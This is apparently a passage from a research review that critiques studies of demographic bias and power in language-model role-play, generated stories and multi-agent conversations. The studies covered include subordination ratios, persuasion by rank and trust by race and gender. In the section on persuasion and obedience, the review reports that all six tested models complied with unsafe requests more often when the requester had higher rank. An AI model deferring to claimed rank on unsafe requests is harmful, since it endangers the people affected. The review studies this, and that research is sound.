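A permutation test would show whether the rise is larger than expected from dividing the same scenes at random. A researcher would shuffle the labels "equal" and "unequal" among the 100 scenes, recalculate the difference in spread, and repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a rise at least as large as the observed one. If 100 of 10,000 shuffles matched or exceeded GPT-4o mini's rise of 0.0286, the p-value would be 0.01.

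Each scene should keep all its scores during the shuffle. This preserves the similarities between pairs, which make the simple calculations above unreliable. Shuffling separately within each area of life would keep five scenes of each kind about work, five about healthcare, and so on. Using the same shuffle for all five models would allow a test of their average rise that accounts for the shared scenes.

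This wouldn't require new replies, since Tan and Lee's interactive page has a link to download their data. The researcher should also apply the noise correction separately in each condition. Otherwise a low p-value might only mean that the unequal scenes had noisier scores.

Even a corrected test couldn't show that power is the reason the two sets of scenes differ, because the sets also have different stories and stakes.

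### Adding a neutral descriptor

The second missing check is a neutral descriptor, a label that adds a detail about the characters but shouldn't affect the reply. For example, the prompt could describe Alex as "a left-handed person who is ambitious and hardworking". Three such labels, say left-handed, tea-drinking and stamp-collecting, would form nine pairs, as many as the disability axis has. A researcher could calculate their spread under equal and unequal power in the same way.

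Suppose that with identity labels, the spread rose from 0.06 between equals to 0.08 under unequal power, and with neutral labels it rose from 0.05 to 0.07. Since both rose by 0.02, we should conclude that the model is more sensitive to any personal detail in the unequal scenes, not to identity in particular. If the neutral spread had stayed at 0.05, identity would be a much better explanation for the increase with identity labels.

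Neutral details probably have some effect. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (2024) gave four models culturally sensitive cues and cues that should be culturally irrelevant. Both kinds significantly changed the answers of every model except GPT-4. In a medical triage study, Yang and colleagues found that in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the same prompt did. Twelve of those 14 effects disappeared when they compared the edit with a paraphrase of similar size, so rerunning the prompt is not a sufficient control.

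The labels need to be chosen carefully. *Principled Personas* (2025), a study of how assigned personas affect performance, treats an attribute's relevance as dependent on the task. A level of education is relevant to solving a maths problem, for example, but a name is not. By that standard, "tea-drinking" would be a poor choice for a scene about a café. The medical test by Bellibatlu and colleagues includes a similar control, which replaces the demographic attribute with a sham one.

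The neutral labels would also help test whom the model assumes it is talking to by default. If "left-handed" moved the replies as far from the baseline as "Hispanic" did, the distance for "Hispanic" would be weak evidence about that assumption.

### What the judge rewards

The judge chose the reply that was more helpful, honest and harmless *to Alex*. This criterion works reasonably well when two colleagues discuss a coding problem, but less well when Blake has duties to other people, as many of the powerful characters do.

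In one unequal scene, Alex asks a senior loan officer for a large business loan. Alex's company has inconsistent cash flow and a history of late loan payments, and the bank's guidelines require a solid record. Refusing may well be right, but approving the loan or softening the refusal would probably look more helpful to Alex. The judge's explanation in the clinical-trial example shows this tendency to favor softer answers, because the judge marked down the firmer refusal as possibly dismissive.

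Tan and Lee acknowledge that they don't fully account for replies that score badly but are appropriate in context. This could affect the comparison between equal and unequal power. A colleague has little to grant or refuse, so the judge mostly compares tone. A loan officer or landlord can decide the matter, so replies that differ in firmness may also differ more in how helpful they seem. The spread in scores would then rise under unequal power even if some of the lower-scoring replies were correct.

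The volunteers' ratings moderately support the judge's. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three volunteers' kappas with the judge were 0.529, 0.288 and 0.523, which average 0.447. If wins, losses and draws were equally common, that average would mean agreeing on about 63% of the pairs. The volunteers agreed less with one another, with a score of 0.340 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters.

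Tan and Lee argue that the judge is a reasonable substitute for people because individual volunteers tended to agree with it more than with one another. This suggests that the judge's choices are not unusual, but also that people lack a very stable standard for which of these replies is better. A small difference in win rate is therefore hard to interpret.

Tan and Lee also point out that the volunteers rated the judge's explanations and verdicts 4.117 out of 5 on average. Where a volunteer had chosen differently from the judge, the average was 2.869, close to neutral, which they take as further support. But one volunteer averaged 3.6 in these cases, leaning towards agreement with verdicts they had just contradicted, as one would expect if fluent explanations were persuading people. The first-stage choices weren't entirely independent of the judge's approach either, because the instructions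 began with two worked examples that explained each verdict in the judge's style.

Random mistakes by the judge would mostly add noise and shrink real differences. Holding one group to a different standard would be a more serious problem. The volunteers also saw the identity labels, so the check wouldn't detect a stereotype they shared with the judge. Changing the labels in the judge's prompt would detect it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes a test of this kind with labels for an author's gender, race or educational status. Tan and Lee give agreement only for all 100 pairs together, which doesn't show whether the judge was equally reliable for each group or in both power conditions.

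### Whether the scenes isolate power

Tan and Lee say that their study does not formally define power disparity or strictly control the details of power, and that dividing scenes into two categories simplifies real relationships. These limitations are visible in one of their equal-power scenes, where Alex and Blake, co-managers at an investment bank, disagree about whether to invest in a startup, and Alex needs Blake's agreement to go ahead. They have the same rank, but Blake can veto the plan, much as the supervisor can veto the employee's presentation.

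If several equal scenes give Blake this kind of control, the comparison understates the effect of power. It may overstate that effect if the unequal scenes involve greater need, as with the patient who wants the vaccine, because some of the difference could come from the stakes instead. The published results don't show which error is larger.

Tan and Lee checked the balance of power themselves, but an independent check would have been stronger. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) asked three annotators whether one character in each of their own character pairs, such as a principal and a teacher, had higher status. On average, the annotators saw a difference in 96.5% of the pairs, with high agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.73). If annotators similarly rated all 100 role-play scenes for both power and stakes,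 a researcher could test whether the spread rises with one while the other stays the same.

### Newer models and subtler cues

Tan and Lee say they used small models because their computing resources were limited, and they call their findings preliminary. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on newer or larger models. The closest later work, by Vijjini and colleagues, includes GPT-5 but varies the characters' rank rather than their demographic identity, so it can't confirm or contradict the results.

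Newer models still respond to assigned identities. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) identified 506 cases in which agents running on GPT-5.4 made different choices depending on the identity they had to adopt. The cases cover all 17 areas of daily life studied, from household activities to government services. Two other models generally showed the same biases. For instance, agents with a non-binary identity tended to favour privacy in all three models. These results make it plausible that Blake's identity would still affect a current model's replies, but they don't show whether the effect would be larger when Blake has power.

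The explicit labels probably make the differences between identities look larger than subtler cues would. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models write as people from different groups and counted the words that set each group's text apart. In all five models, the counts varied less between groups when the prompt signalled identity with a name instead of an explicit label. For Llama-70B, the estimated standard deviation fell from about 8 to about 2 in the study's reference condition. An employee named Alejandro might therefore get a reply much closer to the baseline than one described as "a Hispanic".

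## Stories the models write about dominant and subordinate characters

Tan and Lee fixed the characters' identities and compared what the model wrote for them. Other researchers instead specify which character holds power and leave out race and gender, so the model has to supply them. If it keeps assigning the same groups to the weaker role, it associates those groups with that role.

Earlier studies of generated text mostly named a group in the prompt. *Marked Personas* (2023) asked models to describe people from named groups, and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used more racial stereotypes than human writers given the same prompts. In *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues used prompts that did not name a group. Between August and November 2023, they collected 500,000 stories of about 100 words each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2.

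### The prompts

Shieh and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios set in the United States. Fifteen take place at school, 15 take place at work, and 20 involve romantic partners, friends or siblings. Each scenario has a power-neutral and a power-laden version, for a total of 100 prompts. Each model answered every prompt 1,000 times.

A neutral school prompt is for a story about "an American student who excels in science class", while the power-laden version is about an American star student who mentors a struggling student in the same class. In the work prompts, the neutral story is about a doctor who works an overtime shift, and the power-laden one is about a doctor who treats a patient in need. In the relationship prompts, the neutral story is about two partners who go on a date, and the power-laden one is about a person who pays the bill on a date with a partner.

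The neutral school and work stories have only one main character, who is always successful. They show whom a model picks as a typical good student or doctor, but not whom it would pick as a second character of equal standing. Only the neutral relationship stories have two characters of equal standing.

The power-laden prompts also cover very different kinds of inequality. A doctor can decide what happens to a patient, but a star student can only offer help. One of the work prompts is about a cashier who catches a customer trying to steal. As in the role-play scenes, both power and stereotypes about grades, illness or crime could therefore affect the results.

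### Inferring race from first names

About 91% of the responses referred to characters by first name only, so Shieh and colleagues inferred race from first names. They used *fractional counting*, which divides each name among several groups instead of assigning it to one:

share of a group for a name = people with that name who belong to the group / all people with that name

Most of these shares come from Florida's voter records, which cover about 27 million people. Of the people called Maria, 72.3% identify as Latino, so ten characters called Maria count as 7.23 Latino characters and 2.77 characters from other groups. The records have no separate category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin or for Pacific Islanders. For these groups, the researchers used the countries of origin of people with Wikipedia biographies, which is a rougher guide.

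A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 extracted the names from the stories. On 4,600 stories the researchers labelled by hand, 98.1% of the names it extracted were correct and it missed fewer than 1%, so extraction errors can't explain large differences. It is harder to know whether the models associate a name with the same demographic groups as the Florida voters who have it.

### The subordination ratio

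To compare the two roles in the power-laden stories, Shieh and colleagues calculated a *subordination ratio* for each group:

R = (group's share of subordinate characters) / (group's share of dominant characters)

A ratio of 1 means the group is equally common in both roles. A higher ratio means it is more common in the subordinate role, and a lower ratio means it is more common in the dominant role. The same calculation works for a single name. The table gives the counts for some common names in the 75,000 neutral and 75,000 power-laden school stories, with all five models combined.

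| Name | Most likely group | Neutral | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Latino (72%) | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | Latino (87%) | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | Black (73%) | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Amari | Black (86%) | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Priya | Asian (68%) | 0 | 52 | 21 | 0.40 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African (71%) | 0 | 0 | 134 | undefined |
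| Sarah | White (83%) | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | White (88%) | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |

Maria was the struggling student in about 18% of the power-laden stories and the star student in about 0.5%. She appeared in about 0.7% of the neutral stories, so she was rare except as the struggling student. Sarah and John were about twice as common in the dominant role as in the subordinate one. In one of Claude's stories, John tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her first language.

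The result for Maria held in all five models. Across all the power-laden stories, her ratio was between about 6 and 17 in each model. However, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 produced about four-fifths of the subordinate Marias, so the combined counts mostly reflect those two.

### Exceptions to the pattern

The effect of a character's gender depended on the setting. In stories set at school, white female characters were dominant in all five models. Their median ratio of subordinate to dominant roles was 0.25, so they were four times as common among the star students as among the struggling ones. In stories set at work, white male characters were dominant in every model (median ratio 0.69), while female characters in general tended to be subordinate. In stories about straight couples with unequal finances, the man was dominant in 66.4% of cases.

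Amari and Priya were more often star students than struggling ones, and PaLM 2 wrote all of their star-student stories. But in stories about work, Priya was the subordinate character 490 times and never the dominant one.

Some typically white names also had high ratios of subordinate to dominant roles. Claude made James subordinate 3,759 times and dominant 652 times, and PaLM 2 made Mary subordinate 8,155 times and dominant 1,636 times. These models seem to reuse certain names for particular roles, so the ratio for a single name is weak evidence about a group.

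The pattern is stronger across many names. Shieh and colleagues calculated a ratio for each combination of group, gender, model, and area of life, giving more weight to racially distinctive names. Asian, Black, Latino, and Middle Eastern or North African characters were subordinate in 104 of 120 combinations, and white characters in 1 of 30.

The relationship stories include some about characters with equal power, and comparing against these makes the result for Maria less clear. She appeared 329 times in the 100,000 stories about equals. In the same number of unequal stories, she was dominant 1,561 times and subordinate 2,439 times, a subordinate-to-dominant ratio of 1.6. She was more common in both roles than in the stories about equals, so a link between her name and subordination does not fully explain how often she was subordinate. John's ratio was 0.23, still much lower than hers.

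### Why some ratios reach the hundreds

Shieh and colleagues claim that, in stories the models write, characters from some groups are hundreds or thousands of times more likely to be subordinate than dominant. The largest ratio they discuss is 1,308.6, for Latino male students in Claude's stories.

They kept only names whose share for the group was above a cut-off and calculated the subordination ratio. They repeated this for every whole-number cut-off from 1% to 100% and took the median. A high cut-off removes names that many groups share, but it can also leave very few dominant characters to divide by.

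Across all its stories about characters with unequal power, Claude gave the name Juan to 1,380 subordinate characters and one dominant character. Shieh and colleagues highlighted these counts in a short version of the study, published in October 2025. They described the characters in that version as struggling and star students, but the full paper's table gives the same counts for school, work and relationships combined.

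The ratio of 1,380 is very uncertain because it rests on a single dominant character. If Claude produced an average of four dominant Juans over many repeats of the experiment, the ratio based on that average would be 345, but about 9% of the repeats would still produce one or none. Claude clearly tends to make Juan subordinate, but the ratio could easily be several times too high or too low.

If a name never appears in one of the roles, the ratio is zero or undefined. For such names the researchers used *Laplace smoothing*, which usually adds 1 to each count. The name Ahmed, which appears 134 times as a struggling student and never as a star student, would then have a ratio of 135/1 = 135. Adding 0.5 instead would nearly double the ratio, to 134.5/0.5 = 269, even though the stories are the same.

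Large ratios can also describe rare events. PaLM 2's ratio for Middle Eastern or North African men at work was 350.7, but Ahmed, its most common distinctive name for this group, appeared only 70 times in its 50,000 power-laden stories.

The difference between a name's shares in the two roles is easier to interpret than the ratio. In the school stories, Maria's share was about 18 percentage points higher among struggling students than among star students, while Ahmed's was only 0.2 points higher. With smoothing, Ahmed has the larger ratio, but a reader of these stories would meet a struggling Maria about 100 times as often as a struggling Ahmed. No star student was called Ahmed, which is still a problem because a reader with that name would never see himself in the better role.

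### The word "American"

In the power-laden prompts, "American" describes only the dominant character. A model might make the other character foreign for contrast, which would produce more names like Maria and Ahmed in the subordinate role. The neutral relationship prompts describe both characters as American, so they don't encourage this contrast.

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same 500,000 stories for characters with a stated nationality other than American. In the power-laden stories, they found 8,919 mentions of a non-American nationality for the subordinate character and 145 for the dominant one, a ratio of 61.5 to 1.

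The weaker roles often followed a national stereotype. Of the characters from India, Pakistan, Russia or Ukraine, 59% were new employees mentored by an American software developer. Of those from a group of eight countries that included Guatemala, Haiti and Kenya, 57.5% were patients of an American doctor. Italy accounted for 42% of the foreign nationalities among dominant characters, nearly always in stories where someone of Italian descent taught a friend or partner to cook.

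Among subordinate characters, the most common foreign nationality was Mexican (18.4%), followed by French (12.4%) and Indian (12.2%). A French friend who is learning poker doesn't fit the usual stereotypes of disadvantaged groups, so France's high rank suggests that contrast with the American character explains part of the pattern. But this contrast is a poor explanation for the results for Jamal, a common name among Black Americans. Characters with that name were subordinate 154 times in workplace stories and dominant only once.

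To test other countries, Nguyen and colleagues replaced "American" with each of 195 countries, as in "a star student from Iran". They used the 50 power-laden prompts and collected 292,500 stories from GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025. Only 172 stories gave a character a foreign nationality, always the subordinate one. Prompts about someone from the United States produced 21 of these stories, the most for any country, followed by the Netherlands with six.

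When a prompt states the first character's nationality, models make the second character foreign mainly if the first is American, perhaps because stories set in the United States often include immigrants.

Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that the newer model behaves much like the older ones, but its rate for American prompts was less than half of theirs. The newer model's rate was 21 in 1,500 stories, or 1.4%, which they compare with 1.8% in the earlier data. The 1.8% comes from dividing by all 500,000 earlier stories, half of which were neutral, while all 1,500 new stories were power-laden. Dividing by the 250,000 power-laden stories gives 3.6%. The newer model may be less biased in this respect, or the change from "American" to "from the United States" may have caused the drop.

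This is the closest available repeat on a newer model, but it counted nationalities rather than names, so it doesn't show whether models still cast Maria as the struggling student. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 650,000 open-ended stories by 23 recent models in ten languages and found harmful stereotypes, usually specific to a language or cultural region. They studied stereotypes in general rather than who gets the weaker role.

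### Naming the weaker character's identity

Researchers can also state both the power relation and the weaker character's identity, then examine what the model writes about. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) does this for sexual orientation and gender identity with four open-weight models. Its scenes involve a landlord and a tenant, a doctor and a patient, a professor and a student, a supervisor and an employee, and two friends.

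In the unequal scenes, the identity always belongs to the weaker character. In half the prompts the model plays the powerful character, such as a supervisor discussing an employee's performance, and in the other half it plays the weaker one, such as a student asking a professor for a recommendation letter. The researchers compared queer identities, such as "gay man" or "trans woman", with unmarked ones, such as "man", and with marked non-queer ones, such as "straight man". The marked non-queer group helps show whether any label for sexuality or gender has the same effect.

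They removed the identity terms from the responses, sorted the responses into topics with a statistical model, and measured how much the mix of topics differed between groups. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each group's mix with the average of the two:

D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the two groups' topic shares, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. D is 0 when the groups have identical shares and 1 when they have no topics in common. If 90% of the replies to one group are about deadlines and 10% are about identity, and the split for another group is 60% and 40%, D is about 0.09.

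In every scene and every model, the topics for queer identities differed significantly from those for both other groups. For instance, the doctors' conversations with queer patients were disproportionately about sexual health or gender transition, while those with other patients covered a broader range of health problems. The presence of a label can't fully explain the difference, because the topics for queer identities also differed from those for the marked non-queer group.

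Each score combines prompts in which the model plays the doctor with prompts in which it plays the patient, so the scores don't isolate the powerful character's behaviour. They don't distinguish a doctor who keeps asking about a patient's transition from a patient who brings it up, though these are different problems.

The scores also cannot show whether unequal power changes the effect of identity, even though the friends in one scene hold equal power. The researchers fitted a separate set of topics to each scene, so a divergence of 0.2 between friends and 0.3 at work would not mean that identity mattered more at work. Using a single set of topics for all the scenes would make the scores more comparable, although the subject matter would still differ.

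The conversations between friends show that the effect doesn't require unequal power. Ghosal and colleagues removed the identity terms from a sample of these conversations and had LGBTQ+ annotators guess the character's identity. From the guesses, they estimated that 38% of Gemma 3's conversations with queer characters and 74% of Llama 3.3's contained a clear signal of the character's identity.

### Pairs of the same gender

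When a story about a man and a woman gives one of them more status, gender may not be the reason, because stories often have a leader and a follower. To isolate the effect of gender, a study also needs stories about two women and stories about two men.

*From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025) included this control in a study of six models that accept both images and text. The main experiment used 1,440 prompts, each about one man and one woman. Some pairs had a clear hierarchy, such as a class monitor and a classmate, while others were couples, teammates, or consultants and clients. The study used language models to label which character had the higher status and which was the main character, and other software to count features such as emotion words.

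The larger models often gave the woman the higher status. In GPT-4o's stories where the characters differed in status, the woman ranked above the man more often than the reverse, by 13 percentage points according to one judge and 25 according to another. Because the judges disagreed, the size of the effect is uncertain.

For the control, Xu and Wang used four open models and scenes without a formal hierarchy. They measured only how unequal the two characters were, not which one had the advantage. The table shows six of their eight measures.

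| Difference between the two characters | Man and woman | Two women | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|
| One has higher status (share of stories) | 0.457 | 0.479 | 0.511 |
| Only one is the main character (share of stories) | 0.668 | 0.687 | 0.683 |
| Warmth of personality | 0.253 | 0.287 | 0.248 |
| Times as the subject of a sentence | 2.310 | 1.538 | 1.659 |
| Emotion words | 16.921 | 13.802 | 13.664 |
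| Share of positive sentences | 0.256 | 0.157 | 0.172 |

Same-gender pairs were unequal in status slightly more often than pairs of a man and a woman. Mixed pairs were clearly more unequal only on the last three measures in the table, and on those the average difference within same-gender pairs was still about 64% to 81% of the difference within mixed pairs. Gender can therefore account for only part of the imbalance.

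Gender can still determine which character has higher status. Suppose one character has higher status in 46 of 100 stories about mixed-gender pairs and in 46 of 100 stories about same-gender pairs. If that character were the woman in all 46 mixed-gender stories, both sets would have the same amount of inequality, but its direction in the mixed-gender set would depend entirely on gender. A study needs the same-gender pairs as a control to measure how much inequality is normal in a story, and the mixed-gender pairs to measure how often each gender has the higher status.

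Xu and Wang didn't run the control on scenes with a formal hierarchy, so it can't show whether gender adds more to the imbalance when one character is the other's boss than when they are teammates.

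## Simulated conversations between agents of different rank or identity

In a simulated conversation, each character is an *agent*, a copy of a language model with its own instructions, and the agents take turns replying to each other. Researchers can measure whether one agent changes another's stated position, which a single reply or story can't show. Some of these studies vary the agents' rank, and others vary their race or gender.

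### Rank without demographics

Vijjini and colleagues used 14 pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, bishop and priest, and head chef and sous chef. They gave each character a short biography and ran conversations of up to 15 turns with six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. They looked for four effects of status that psychologists have found in people.

People who lead a group tend to say "we" more and "I" less than the other members. Among the models tested, GPT-4.1 reproduced this pattern most clearly. Its high-status characters used words like "I" and "my" less often than its low-status characters did (1.7% of words versus 2.3%) and words like "we" and "our" more often (3.7% versus 2.9%). GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, the two Llama models a much weaker one, and Qwen 2.5 7B and Microsoft's Phi almost none.

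People of lower status also tend to adapt their style to the person they are talking to. To test this, Vijjini and colleagues first measured how characters in each role talk to others in the same role. Suppose pronouns make up 1% of a principal's words to other principals and 4% of a teacher's words to other teachers. A principal talking to a teacher is matching the teacher's style if the principal's rate is closer to 4% than to 1%. The score counts how many of eight word categories show such matching. Characters played by the Llama, Qwen and Phi models scored between 6 and about 7, but the low-status ones did not score significantly higher than the high-status ones. The GPT models scored about 4, the score expected by chance if each category were equally likely to match or not.

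The effects on persuasion and obedience matter more for safety. In each persuasion test, the agents continued an existing dialogue from two of its turns, for example about whether a school district should spend more on special education. GPT-5 then judged whether the listener was at least partly persuaded. With Qwen 2.5 7B, low-status persuaders succeeded 25.0% of the time and high-status persuaders 30.9%. With GPT-5, the figures were 15.7% and 18.2%. High-status persuaders also succeeded more often with the other four models. All six models complied with unsafe requests somewhat more often when the requester had the higher rank.

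These gaps don't show which character's rank matters. When the persuader changes from teacher to principal, the listener changes from principal to teacher, so the gap could arise because principals are more convincing or because teachers are easier to convince. Comparing a principal and a teacher who each try to persuade the same teacher would separate the two explanations. The researchers ran conversations between characters with the same role, but only to measure style. The biographies also include some identity details by accident, since one principal is Hispanic and one assistant coach is a woman.

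### What changes the effect of rank

Vijjini and colleagues conclude that rank affects persuasion less in larger models. In their main results for Llama 3.1, the gap in success rate between high-status and low-status persuaders is 6.1 percentage points for the 8B model and 1.6 for the 70B model. However, a more detailed table in the paper lists a different success rate for the 70B model's high-status persuaders, which would make its gap 5.6 points. If that figure is right, size made little difference in Llama. The gap also shrank with size in Qwen (from 4.7 to 1.8 points) and Mistral (from 4.1 to 3.3), so the conclusion may still hold.

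The researchers found no significant difference between versions of two models trained on example answers and versions also trained on which answers people prefer. They infer that the effects of rank come mainly from pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. That is plausible, but both versions had already had further training, so a direct test would include the pretrained model.

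Prompting had a large effect on GPT-5 and a much weaker one on the smaller models. When the instructions defined authority bias and asked for none of it, GPT-5's low-status persuaders succeeded 1.6% of the time and its high-status persuaders 1.8%. The absolute gap almost disappeared, but almost all attempts at persuasion now failed, and high-status persuaders were still about 12% more successful in relative terms, compared with 16% before. The prompt seems mostly to have made the characters stubborn, whereas a useful fix would leave them open to good arguments from anyone.

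### Expertise, titles and leverage

High rank often implies knowledge, and deferring to someone who knows more can be sensible. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rate how positive film reviews were, then let each revise its rating after seeing the other's. The copy labelled a junior trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the copy labelled a senior expert and team leader did so in 24%. When Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave the weaker model the senior title, the title no longer had an effect, and both models deferred about 75% of the time. The senior label combines expertise with leadership, so the experiment can't show which produced the deference.

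Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, used a classic theory of social power to sort nine roles by whether their authority comes from formal position, personal respect or expertise. An agent labelled "General Public" and an agent in one of these roles discussed which of two texts was better. The researchers recorded how often the public agent's choice matched the authority's first choice, before the authority had spoken and again at later turns. The table shows the average rise in agreement by the fourth turn, in percentage points, calculated from their published figures for two sets of texts.

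| Source of authority | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (judge, foreman, management) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expertise (specialist, expert, attorney) | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that respect and expertise sway other agents more than formal position does. GPT-4o's results support this, but in DeepSeek R1, position had as much effect as expertise on one set of texts and slightly more on the other. Agreement was already high before DeepSeek's authorities spoke, which left less room for differences. The grouping is also debatable, since a supervisor's authority usually comes from the job.

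A second experiment kept the text of a conversation between two members of the public and changed only the second speaker's label. With GPT-4o on the FairEval texts, the two speakers' first choices agreed 91% of the time when both were members of the public, but 54% to 74% of the time with eight of the nine authority labels. Choi and colleagues therefore argue that authorities win mainly because they hold their position while the other agent gives way, as it would with anyone. Agreement dropped much less for DeepSeek R1 on the same texts, and it did not drop consistently for that model on the Topical-Chat texts.

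None of these labels gives one agent control over what happens to the other. For example, a "judge" comparing two pieces of writing can't sentence anyone. Even when agents have real leverage, they don't necessarily use it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternatives were in a price negotiation and how much time pressure it faced. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. Models may therefore respond more to a title than to the dependence that gives a real supervisor power. If so, a study that changes only titles could miss much of what matters to an employee.

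### Demographics without rank

*From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) varied agents' race and gender and gave them no ranks. The agents either worked on graduate-level science questions or debated issues such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. In the science task, both agents spoke at the same time so that neither had a higher status. The researchers used a model to write every agent's opening argument in advance and kept it fixed when they changed the race or gender label, so a Black agent and a White agent opened with the same words.

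The researchers measured two traits by pairing an agent that had a demographic label with an agent that had none. *Trustworthiness* is the share of cases in which the unlabelled agent switches to the labelled agent's position. *Insistence* is the share in which the labelled agent keeps its own position after hearing the unlabelled one. If the unlabelled agent switches in 70 of 100 cases after hearing an agent labelled as a woman, the labelled agent's trustworthiness is 70%. Neither score depends on whether the agent was right to switch.

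Across three models and both tasks, the gap between the most and least trusted identities averaged 6.7 percentage points, and the corresponding gap in insistence was 4.7 points. As with the spread in Tan and Lee's experiment, some of this is noise. GPT-4o's gender gap in trustworthiness on the science questions was only 1.3 points. With 910 cases for each of five identities, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3 points if the errors were independent. The racial gaps in persuasion, 10 to 13 points, are too large to dismiss as noise.

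The table gives trustworthiness in the persuasion task for most of the identities, in per cent.

| Persuader's label | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 38.3 | 75.4 |
| White | 66.4 | 34.6 | 72.5 |
| Black | 77.5 | 47.5 | 82.1 |
| Hispanic | 76.3 | 40.2 | 79.2 |
| Asian | 78.7 | 42.8 | 79.4 |
| Man | 71.6 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Woman | 77.0 | 44.6 | 80.4 |

White agents were the least trusted racial group in all three models, and in the science task too. Men were the least trusted gender in four of the six combinations of model and task, but the most trusted in one. The paper also describes White agents and men as less insistent, but this pattern is less consistent. With GPT-4o, for example, Black agents were the least insistent racial group in the science task, and Asian agents were the least insistent in the persuasion task.

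White persuaders did slightly worse than those with no label, by 1.5 to 3.7 points, while the other racial labels all raised the success rate, by up to 10.8 points. Much of the racial gap therefore comes from the other groups' gains over the unlabelled persuaders. The results also fit the idea that White is the models' default persona, since with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 that label changed the persuasion results less than any other racial label did.

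Li and colleagues compare the low trust in White people and men with public distrust of elites. Training is another possible explanation. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models and about 500 people per survey the same descriptions of invented individuals. Both rated how close they would let each individual come socially, on a seven-point scale from keeping the person out of Germany to accepting them as family. Models rated men up to 0.26 points lower than women, while the human respondents showed no significant difference. Some models also rated Syrians above Poles or Ukrainians, although the human respondents were less accepting of people from mainly Muslim countries. Weeber and colleagues suspect that explicitly naming a disadvantaged group triggers the polite answers that models learn in later training. Li and colleagues also used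 explicit labels, so indicating identity through a name or dialect instead might produce a smaller bonus, or even a penalty.

Agents also tended to agree more with others who shared their label. In the persuasion task, Gemini's agents gave way 33.7% of the time on average across all racial pairings and 46.0% of the time when both agents had the same race. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025), however, agents preferred partners who shared their politics over partners of the same race. A shared racial label might therefore increase agreement partly because it suggests shared opinions.

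These biases can make a group's answers worse. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o agents discuss the science questions for several rounds. The final answers were 10% more accurate when Black agents started with the right answer and White agents with the wrong one than when the labels were reversed.

### Why the two effects don't add up

The two studies' results can't simply be added to estimate the combined effect of rank and gender. If high rank makes a persuader 6 points more successful and being a woman makes her 4 points more successful, adding the two gives a female principal a 10-point advantage over a male teacher. But that sum assumes that gender and power don't interact, so that the gender gap is the same at every rank, and whether this is true is what we want to find out. The two studies also used different models, topics and definitions of success.

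Research on people suggests that the effects of gender can depend on rank. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) describes role congruity theory, which holds that people expect women to be warm and leaders to be assertive, so they judge women in charge as less suitable even when they perform equally well. A woman's gender could therefore help her as a colleague but hurt her as a boss. *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power* (2017) found that in workplace messages, superiors in mostly female groups displayed power openly less often than their subordinates did, but it found no such difference in mostly male groups.

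### A design that crosses rank with identity

A study has to vary rank and identity together to estimate how they interact. Suppose one character asks another to approve a project. The asker can be the listener's junior, equal or senior, and each character can belong to group A or group B, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions. The project and the opening request stay the same in all of them. The invented figures below show how often the listener agrees, averaged over the listener's identity.

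| Invented approval rates (%) | Group A asks | Group B asks | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee asks supervisor | 26 | 19 | 7 |
| Colleague asks colleague | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Supervisor asks employee | 35 | 32 | 3 |

The power interaction for employees is 7 − 2 = 5 points, so group B loses an extra 5 points when it depends on the listener. For supervisors it is 3 − 2 = 1 point. Swapping the ranks therefore shows whether a group does worse mainly when it has less power or does worse at any rank.

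Varying the listener's identity matters because agents favour their own group. If every supervisor came from group A, employees from group B would get fewer approvals even if supervisors from group B favoured their own group just as much. Researchers could mistake this for a bias against group B in particular.

An interaction is harder to detect than a simple gap because it combines the errors of four averages. With the figures above, a study would need about 2,400 independent conversations behind each average, or roughly 14,400 per model, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point interaction. Reusing the same projects in every condition would reduce the number needed, because differences between projects would largely cancel out. The study would also need neutral descriptors as a control, as the role-play experiment did.

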